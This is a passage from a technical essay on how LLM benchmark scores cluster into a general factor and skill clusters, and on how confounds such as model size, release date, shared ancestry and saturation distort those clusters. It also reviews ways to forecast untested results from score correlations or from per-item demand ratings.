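Most of these results are compatible, because a general factor and a cluster can explain different parts of the same score, as in the earlier example with two chat tests and two tool tests.

The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are also compatible with a general factor. Models' scores correlated at 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. A general factor would produce these correlations if its loadings were about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The correlation between any two of the factors would then be the product of their loadings, which for reasoning and language modelling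 is 0.51 × 0.43, or about 0.22. This is only a possibility, because the study covered 29 models and the 95% interval for the correlation between reasoning and language modelling runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, and their analysis has no separate general factor. If most tasks share a general factor, it would have to be spread across the eight, so their result can't show that a general factor is absent.

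A strong general factor, conversely, does not rule out clusters. Ilić and Gignac report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, which means that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in the total score. Omega hierarchical can be that high even when the clusters are strong, because adding up many tests averages out what is specific to each cluster. If there were forty tests in twenty pairs, with the same loadings as in the four-test example, the general factor would contribute 640 units of variance to the total score, the twenty pair factors 32 and error 8. Omega hierarchical would be 640/680, also 0.94, although the general factor would explain just 40% of the variance in any one test. The clusters would therefore matter for predicting a particular test, even though they could be ignored when ranking models overall.

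Sharma and colleagues report an even higher omega, 0.998, but they calculated it from a single-factor model, so their formula has no term for clusters. With 428 items, the formula would give about 0.98 even if every item had a loading of just 0.3. Their comparison of questions within and between subjects is much better evidence.

### Why the counts differ

The choice of benchmarks limits which clusters an analyst can find, because a cluster shows up only if at least two benchmarks measure it. If ten benchmarks each tested a different skill, the part of each score due to that skill would look like error, and the analysis would show only the general factor. Maimon and colleagues, with 44 tasks, were far more likely than Krakauer, with five, to include two or more tests of the same narrow skill.

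The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method that rates tasks on 18 predefined capabilities, point out that a capability produces no factor if nearly every model in the sample has it or nearly every model lacks it, because it then creates no differences between models. They attribute the disagreement between studies mainly to changing samples of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. They also think it is inconsistent to credit language models with one to three capabilities while describing their abilities as jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others. I don't fully agree, because a model can be jagged due to differences specific to single tasks, which factor analysis treats as error.

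ADeLe explains why a short list of factors is never a full list of what models can do, but its argument does not settle how many factors there are.

Sometimes the analyst chooses the number of factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses four correlated skills, tied to four benchmarks chosen for their variety. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to individual questions from six benchmarks, because three gave stable and readable results across random splits of the data.

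In that last analysis, TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, loaded most strongly on a factor of its own. Burnell and colleagues placed it in a reasoning factor, and Maimon and colleagues placed a version with written answers in an instruction-following factor. An evaluator who wanted to extend a TruthfulQA result to other benchmarks in its cluster would choose different benchmarks depending on which study they used.

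### One ability, or many that rise together

Even if everyone agreed that the scores show a general factor, it could have several causes. Epoch AI contrasts two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

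The early history of language models supports the deep reading. Training on ordinary web text improved performance on many language tasks that specialised models had dominated, without separate work on each. Test scores also correlate more strongly across models than across people. Ilić and Gignac report an average correlation of 0.73 for their models, against 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. Part of the gap arises because longer tests are less noisy, but the average was still 0.63 among the six tests with 52 items or fewer.

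Those high correlations are weaker evidence of a single factor because the models were released at different times. Suppose two skills are unrelated within any one generation of models, but developers improve both in step from each generation to the next. If differences between generations account for 80% of the variance in each skill, the two will correlate at 0.8 across all models even without a common ability. For example, one Epoch AI benchmark covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

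Krakauer reviews other explanations psychologists have proposed for how a general factor can arise without a general ability. In sampling theory, each test draws on many small processes, and tests correlate because they share some of them. In mutualism, separate skills strengthen each other as they develop. Both have plausible counterparts in language models, which learn from overlapping collections of text.

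There is also some direct evidence of separate skills. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models stood out on agentic tasks but not in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent reading. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling (a correlation of −0.50). Both findings are observational, so other differences between the models could explain them.

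Epoch AI suggests testing the two readings with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close by adapting three neuropsychological tests for language models. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as expected under the deep reading. But scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, barely correlated with that average (0.09). They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, although only six models had both scores.

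The choice between the readings matters little for predicting scores as long as developers keep improving every skill at once. It matters more when a developer neglects some skills, because if skills are independent, the model's general score could be a poor guide to the neglected ones.

### How much clusters add to prediction

The general factor does most of the predictive work for capabilities. Clusters add a useful amount for some benchmarks and almost nothing for others.

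Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and calculated rank correlations between them. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Squaring these gives 62% and 46%, so a benchmark from the same category predicts about 16 percentage points more of the variance in models' ranks than one from a different category. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough. The advantage would probably shrink for an evaluator who already had an average over many benchmarks, because an average measures the general factor better than any one test from another category.

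In the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published, a composite of law, ethics and philosophy questions, from the same cluster as European history, predicts 88% of the variance in European history scores. Under their model, the general factor alone would predict about 69%. This estimate uses a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions, which has a loading of 0.96 on the general factor and correlates at 0.80 with the history test, giving (0.80/0.96)².

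The same calculation gives a different result for a test of elementary mathematics. The general factor would predict about 43% of its variance, and a second test of school mathematics predicts 42%. Both tests are short, which limits how well anything can predict their scores, but a test from the same subject seems to predict no better than the general factor.

Maimon and colleagues show that their eight factors can fill in missing results. Holding out each of 20 models in turn, they used the model's scores on 12 tasks to reconstruct its scores on all 44, with an average squared error of 0.095. They compared the factors with principal components, which did worse, but not with a single general factor, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on having eight factors. The factors did not help match ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 13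 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, while a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86.

The four-axis version of Epoch AI's index predicted hidden scores much better than the single-axis version. But its test-takers included people, who tend to find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions hard. Many models show the opposite pattern. One axis cannot represent both patterns, so some of the improvement must come from separating people from models, and the gain for models alone could be much smaller.

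## Why the clusters change with the models, tasks and period studied

The correlations between benchmarks depend on which models are included, so a cluster may not hold in the untested models an evaluator wants to apply it to. If some models are better than others at everything, for example because they are larger or newer, all the correlations rise. Including many closely related models can raise some correlations and lower others.

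### Model size

Larger models score higher on most benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns measured how much this contributes to the correlations between tasks, using the data from the prediction test described earlier. The 19 tasks belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, and the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested models anyone could submit. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, the average fell to 0.48.

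If model size accounts for a share s of the variance in each of two scores, a correlation of r between them becomes (r − s)/(1 − s) among models of the same size. A share of 0.3 would lower a correlation of 0.64 to 0.49, close to what Kearns found. In his data, the share ranged from 0.12 to 0.52, depending on the task.

In the earlier example, two chat tests and two tool tests correlated at 0.8 within each pair and 0.4 across pairs. If model size accounted for 30% of the variance in each test, the correlations among models of equal size would be 0.71 within pairs and 0.14 across them. Tests within a pair would still correlate strongly, but among these models a chat score would be nearly useless for predicting a tool score.

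Kearns also ran an ordinary factor analysis on the 19 tasks. One dominant factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and models' positions on it correlated with their size (R² = 0.47). He then added model size to the analysis and replaced the straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped one (a logistic link). This gave three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

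Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But his results suggest that the logistic link function accounts for most of the change in the split, because the logistic model without size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) as the one with size. The factors in these models may also correlate with each other, so a general factor could still underlie them.

The link function matters because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling. A straight line counts a rise from 50% to 55% the same as one from 90% to 95%. The logistic version converts an accuracy B into log((B − c)/(1 − B)), where c is the accuracy of random guessing. On a test with four options, the second rise then counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Tasks also improve at different model sizes. In Kearns's data, counting objects improves early, while tracking objects through a series of swaps improves mainly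 in the largest models. His three factors follow this order, so they may partly group tasks by difficulty instead of by skill.

Size still comes far from fully explaining the scores. When Kearns predicted each held-out task from size alone, the average squared error was 3.561, more than twice that of either his factors or principal components. It did worse than both on all 19 tasks. About 70% of the small gap between factors and components comes from one task, on sequences of events in time, where the error was 5.879 for factors and 10.087 for components.

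### Release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, so analysts often control for release date instead. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and overall capability across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that a few scores spread over many years inflate correlations, and thinks this helps explain some of FrontierMath's high correlations, even though current models score differently on it.

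Krakauer tested how release date affected the results from his table, which covers models released from February 2019 to December 2025. For the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. The line accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After he removed the trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Release date therefore explains only part of the general factor in this sample.

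Krakauer also analysed shorter periods separately, so the models in each analysis were close in date. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to laboratories specialising. The first component explained 64% for the latest models, but that figure comes from four models on four benchmarks.

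The smaller groupings changed more. After removing each period's first component, Krakauer found that the correlation between MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in the second. The correlation between GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval fell from 0.41 to 0.32. An evaluator who defined a "hard reasoning" cluster in March 2024 might no longer have found it by September. But each period has only seven models, so the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.13 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8, and chance could have produced much of the change.

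Most of the correlations left after this step are negative. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, though Krakauer reads it as trade-offs between skills. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer reports an average of −0.24 across all 19 models.

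Newer results are similar but uncertain. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a leaderboard snapshot from 6 July 2026, in which each row is one model at one reasoning-effort setting. Zhu extracted three factors from the 96 rows with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

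Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training. The adjusted correlations show whether a model that is unusually good for its date on one benchmark is also unusually good on another, which a developer choosing between models from the same month needs to know.

### Shared ancestry

Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tunes (copies of a base model that have been trained further), merges of several models, or compressed copies. A fine-tune starts with everything its base model learned, and further training usually changes only part of it, so two fine-tunes of the same base tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

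Suppose a table contains 50 fine-tunes of base model A and 50 of base model B, and A happens to be better at both coding and history. Coding and history scores will correlate strongly across the 100 models even if the two skills are unrelated. The formulas for standard errors and fit would use N = 100, but the table has little more than two independent observations for estimating this correlation.

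Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured how similar related models are by correlating pairs of models' right and wrong answers to the same questions. The typical correlation was 0.71 among variants of one base model from the same organisation, compared with 0.50 for models from different providers.

Yang and Chen also trained their own variants of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. These correlated at about 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. The correlation was 0.90 over all questions, because most of them come from MMLU. It was 0.46 for an average that weights the two benchmarks equally, because GSM8K has far fewer questions and so contributes most of the sampling noise. The same models may be near-duplicates on one benchmark and fairly distinct on another, so an analyst can't correct for ancestry with a single smaller value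 of N.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to account for ancestry. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard that Kearns used, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Differences in difficulty between the six benchmarks explained 43% of the variance in scores. The model's contributor explained about 9%, more than its architecture (4%) or its type of deployment and tuning (2%). The contributor label is a proxy for training data, tuning recipes and other unrecorded choices, so the 9% is not an effect of the contributor's identity itself.

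Hardy and colleagues compared six possible factor structures and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Even in the best-fitting structures, some pairs of questions were more correlated than the factors could explain. Psychometricians call this local dependence. Standard models assume it is absent, and it can make a group of similar questions look like a skill. When the researchers reassigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fit well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the questions belong in the analyst's groups.

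The general factor was much more stable than the specific ones. Hardy and colleagues estimated how steeply each factor rises with model size and how reliable that slope is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.97 for the general factor, while the benchmark-specific factors ranged from 0.05 for BIG-Bench Hard to 0.57 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A related index for raw scores was 0.53, but it is calculated differently, so the gap between it and 0.97 is hard to interpret. However, structures of this type tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody has established whether they do so for language models.

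The clusters also depend on the mix of tuned and untuned models. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Analyzing these models together with others will therefore tend to weaken the correlation between the two benchmarks. This effect cannot arise if every model has a chat template.

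When Zhu kept one row per base model to remove related models, the sample shrank from 96 rows to 89. The first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the drop after adjusting for date grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points. Such a large change from removing seven rows suggests that the first factor's share is unstable in a three-factor model.

### The choice of tasks

Adding a single benchmark can change how the others cluster. In Krakauer's five-benchmark set, HumanEval had a weight of 0.45 on the first component, about the same as the rest. When he added MMLU-Pro, HumanEval's weight fell to 0.20, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%. But the number of models with complete scores also fell from 19 to nine, so the two analyses differ in models as well as tasks. This overlap often happens when a table has many gaps. In the data behind *The Price of Intelligence*,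 different benchmarks covered such different sets of models that the correlations left after removing general capability were too sparse to factor.

Some reported changes are smaller than they sound. Krakauer describes a "great rotation" of the general factor when DeepSeek V3 joins the five-benchmark sample, but the first component turned by only 6.4°, where 90° would mean an unrelated direction. Without GPQA Diamond, no new model turned it by more than 0.57°. Including GPQA Diamond did reveal a difference between models that the other four benchmarks had missed.

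Whether a cluster exists can also depend on the analyst's rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include four that imitate paid professional work or tasks with tools. In the three-factor model with the date adjustment, all four loaded on the same factor. But parallel analysis, the method Zhu had chosen in advance, kept only one factor, so the four did not form a separate cluster. The loadings were also imprecise, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.78 for one of the four. Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a scoring format, even if they test different skills.

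### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark saturates when the best models all score near its ceiling, or so close together that chance could explain their differences. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index of saturation and applies it to 60 widely used benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban report that 29 of them showed high or very high saturation.

Saturation lowers the correlation between two benchmarks even when the relationship between them stays the same. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 across all models, and the top models' scores on the first benchmark have a quarter of the original spread. If the same straight line relates the two benchmarks, with the same scatter around it, the correlation among the top models alone will be about 0.32. The first benchmark would then seem to no longer belong to its cluster. Refusal tests on which nearly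 every model scores above 90% have this problem.

Akhtar and colleagues note that a saturated benchmark may separate models again after a major shift in how models work, such as the arrival of reasoning models or tool use.

### What the studies cover

The main factor studies cover quite different generations of models.

| Study | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | GPT-3 and its contemporaries (published in 2023) |
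| Ilić and Gignac | Open models on a public leaderboard in 2023 |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed to submissions in March 2025 |
| Hardy and colleagues | The same leaderboard |
| Maimon and colleagues | Models available by about 2025 |
| Krakauer | February 2019 to December 2025 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Models that Artificial Analysis had tested by early 2026 |
| Zhu | Models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 |

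None of these studies includes a model released after early July 2026. The two with the most models stop in March 2025, when the leaderboard's maintainers closed it because its six benchmarks did not test newer models' reasoning and agentic abilities.

The general factor is the result most likely to hold for a model released in late 2026. It has appeared in samples from 2023 to July 2026, and it remained after adjusting for size and date. No specific cluster has a comparable record. When Maimon and colleagues applied factors from earlier models to newer ones, the prediction error at least tripled. A developer with a new model should treat published clusters as hypotheses about which benchmarks belong together, and check them against recent scores.

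### Checks before relying on a cluster

The analyst should first re-estimate the cluster on other model families. This means splitting the models into two groups, with all descendants of a base model in the same group, and fitting the factors to each group separately. A random split would put close relatives in both groups and make almost any cluster look stable. There is also a theoretical reason for separate fits, since *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 position paper, argues that MMLU cannot be assumed to measure the same thing in models with different fine-tuning.

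*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) is a partial example. It identifies questions that unusually favour one model family and checks whether the same questions do so in models from a separate set of owners. The patterns correlated at 0.31 to 0.59 across its benchmarks, clearly above chance but far from identical. Both sets of models could include fine-tunes from the same families, so this tests whether the patterns hold across owners, which is easier to pass than a test across families. Desai and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole model families instead of single models, which keeps related models from making the results look too precise.

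The cluster should also hold in other periods. An analyst can fit the factors to older models, test them on newer ones, and repeat the analysis within a single year or after adjusting for release date. Desai and colleagues repeated their main analyses by model era. Sample size is the main obstacle. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4 with 80% power takes nearly 40 unrelated models if the two estimates are independent, and Krakauer had seven models per period.

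Finally, the analyst should change the tasks. A real cluster should remain when any one benchmark is removed, and a new benchmark of the same skill should fall into it. The cluster should also remain when the analyst switches from raw accuracies to the logistic version, and it should fit clearly better than random groupings of the same questions.

These checks require scores for old and new models on the same benchmarks, and developers' reports increasingly lack them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Evaluators would have to run the old benchmarks themselves to find out whether an older cluster still holds in such models.

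## Predicting results on tests that have not been run

A developer who has not run a test on a model may be able to forecast the result. One approach uses other models' scores to learn how the new test relates to tests the model has already taken. Another rates what each item in the new test requires and compares that with what the model has done before. Most of the evidence for both approaches comes from capability tests.

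### Forecasting from how scores move together

An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers have to fit a separate law for each model family, because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, and a family rarely has more than five sizes of model to fit it to. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with components extracted from benchmark scores, which are comparable across families.

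The initial analysis covered 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9).

To forecast a new task, the analyst fits an S-shaped curve to the models that have already taken it:

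accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on the three components, and the analyst estimates the β weights and α from the scores. Suppose only the first component matters, with β₁ = 2 and α = −3. Models at 0 and 1 on that component would score 5% and 27%, and a model at 3 would score 95%. An analyst who had seen only the two weaker models could predict the strongest model's score, provided that scores follow the assumed curve.

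Ruan and colleagues tested this on tasks, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, that earlier researchers had called emergent because models seemed to go abruptly from failure to success as they grew. In the standard version of the test, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Predictions based on the components were much more accurate than those based on training compute. In May 2024 they published their curves in advance, and the predictions held up on 20 models released by that September, including Llama-3.1-405B.

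The method also predicted scores on agent tasks accurately, but there is less evidence for this. Ruan and colleagues hid the top tenth of models on two collections of these tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and predicted their scores from the rest. The hidden models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. With so few hidden models, the predictions could have been close by luck.

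Every one of these tests used a task that some models had already taken. The analyst needs scores from those models to estimate the weights, although Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave curves close to those from all 47. Kearns compared his factors with this component method.

Ruan and colleagues also used the method to forecast the effect of an intervention, chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without the prompting and another to scores with it. The gap between the curves, estimated from weaker models, predicted the gain in stronger ones. A developer could likewise apply a mitigation to a dozen small models and extrapolate its effect to a large one. That would forecast the effect on the same test, but not on other tests.

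### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler model that can handle a table with many gaps. It gives each model m a single capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the fitted scale, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

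The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores for 19% of the model-benchmark pairs. In a cross-validation that hid a tenth of the scores at a time, the mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, but this figure is inflated because some of that variance comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Within single benchmarks, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variance for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

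An error of 10 points may be acceptable for comparing capabilities but would be serious for many safety scores. A model that refuses 89% of harmful requests complies with 11 times as many as one that refuses 99%. None of the 38 benchmarks tests refusal, bias or a similar safety property, so the error on such tests could be larger or smaller than 10 points.

Ho and colleagues also tried to predict a measure outside their table, the time horizon reported by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the capability score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing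 real software bugs, did worse than guessing the average, even though the METR tasks are mostly about software. An average over many benchmarks can evidently predict better than one benchmark from the right domain, although some of these comparisons involved few models.

The prediction errors also form a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. If the same models also beat their predictions on other coding tests, those tests would form a skill cluster, and an analyst could use a model's result on one to correct the forecast for another.

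Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each benchmark, a fitted curve converts an index value into an expected score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. A highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field, so Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall value of 160.

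A new benchmark has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope, so at least two models have to be tested on it before the formula can predict other models' scores. Those two models' scores also need to be well away from 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models had scored near zero. If so, forecasts for future models on those benchmarks would be too low.

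### Forecasting from what each item demands

ADeLe, the method that rates tasks on predefined capabilities, can predict results on a test before any model has taken it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two describe how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale has a rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, and three example items for each level.

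To profile a test, a language model reads each item and rates it on every scale. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved from Sally's basket while she was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The ratings for all the items make up the test's demand profile. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rater and checked its ratings against the consensus of five people on a sample of items. Agreement averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

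To profile a model, the evaluator runs it on items that already have ratings. Zhou and colleagues assembled 16,108 such items from 20 benchmarks. For each scale, they plotted the model's success rate against the demand level, using only items on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. Repeating the hardest items 500 times in the test would sharply lower the model's average score but not change its ability, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

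Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives a simple forecast and a reason for it. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4. But for their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It learns from one model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure, then estimates the chance of success on a new item. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

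They compared it with a Llama-3.1-8B model they fine-tuned to predict success directly from the question's text. The table shows averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance of success to an item the model passed than to one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast success rate and the actual one.

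| Items to predict | Demand ratings: AUROC | Demand ratings: calibration error | Fine-tuned Llama: AUROC | Fine-tuned Llama: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

The two forecasters distinguished successes from failures equally well on familiar tasks, but the one using demand ratings did better as the items became less familiar. Its larger advantage was in calibration. On new benchmarks, its forecast success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. A developer deciding whether a system is reliable enough to use needs roughly accurate probabilities, so calibration may matter more than the modest gain in AUROC.

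The gain in AUROC from using demand ratings also varied by model. On new benchmarks, AUROC rose from the baseline's 0.740 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.704 to 0.710 for o1, the strongest model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard items, because a forecaster can't learn where a model fails if the model seldom fails. Calibration error for o1 was still far lower with demand ratings (0.015 against 0.095).

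A summary by the ADeLe Team on Microsoft's website reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROC values of 0.882 and 0.870 for these two models on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the values were 0.826 and 0.818.

Demand ratings can also show what a dataset measures without using any model's scores. The ADeLe Team compared 14 benchmarks with their designers' claims and found that nine measured none of the capabilities claimed. The standard is strict, because a benchmark counts as measuring a capability only if its items cover a range of demand levels. Still, the ratings offer a way to judge which datasets are similar without relying on their names. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of items for evaluating models.

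### Comparing the two approaches

No study described here tests the two approaches on the same forecasts. Ho and colleagues predict average benchmark scores, while Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model passes or fails individual items, so their error figures are not comparable.

The approaches need different data. Suppose a bank has written a new test of whether an assistant handles payment instructions correctly. To use the correlations between scores, the bank would have to run the test on perhaps a dozen models. It could then forecast the score of any other model that has results on the familiar benchmarks. To use demand ratings, it would need results on the rated items only from the model whose score it wants to forecast. A language model could rate the new test the same day.

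The ADeLe Team criticizes the Epoch index on the same grounds as factor analysis, because the index's scale also depends on the models and benchmarks in the table. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's value may shift slightly when new data are added, but the scale is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate of frontier models' yearly improvement was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. However, random subsets resemble the full set, so this check cannot show how the scale would change with very different tests.

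Both approaches have trouble with a task unlike any in the table, but the failure is easier to notice with correlations. If the payment test depends on a skill that the familiar benchmarks miss, the dozen models' scores will fit the curve badly, and the bank will know not to trust the forecast. A demand-based forecaster will still produce a chance of success for every item, even if no scale covers the missing skill, so the bank would discover the error only by running the test.

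The main weakness of demand ratings is the choice of scales. Experts drew the 18 scales from psychology and earlier AI research, and accurate predictions do not show that they chose the right ones. Zhou and colleagues got comparable accuracy with only six of them. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of taxonomy is not very important if the analyst then builds a predictive model. It also acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version.

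None of the 18 scales describes whether a model will refuse a request, which is a more basic gap for safety tests. A request to write a keylogger, for example, would rate moderate on knowledge of computing and low on most other scales. ADeLe could use these ratings to forecast whether the model can write the program, but the developer wants to know whether it will refuse.

### Propensities can be too high or too low

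*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends demand ratings to propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. In the standard models of ability, having more of an ability never makes success less likely, but an AI model can fail by having too much or too little of a propensity.

They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so a model trying to earn the most should take the $30 gamble. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500. Only models with moderate risk aversion will choose correctly.

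Each item therefore has two limits, b_l and b_u, instead of a single difficulty. If θ is the model's propensity, the chance of success is

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

The first curve falls towards zero when the propensity is too low and the second when it is too high. The constant A makes the chance of a correct choice exactly 100% in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the curves steeper for narrow bands so that the chance stays close to 50% at each limit. They place the limits for the gamble at −3 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more risk aversion. With their formula and a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose correctly, a model at 1 has a 54% chance and a model at 3 has a 4% chance. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve no longer has any effect and the formula becomes the ordinary one for abilities.

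Correlations between test scores can miss differences in behavior when models get the same score for different reasons. Suppose half the questions on a test can be answered from the text provided, and the model should say that the other half are unanswerable. A model that always answers might score 50%, and so would one that always declines. On a second test with only unanswerable questions, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, a difference that their scores on the first test would not predict.

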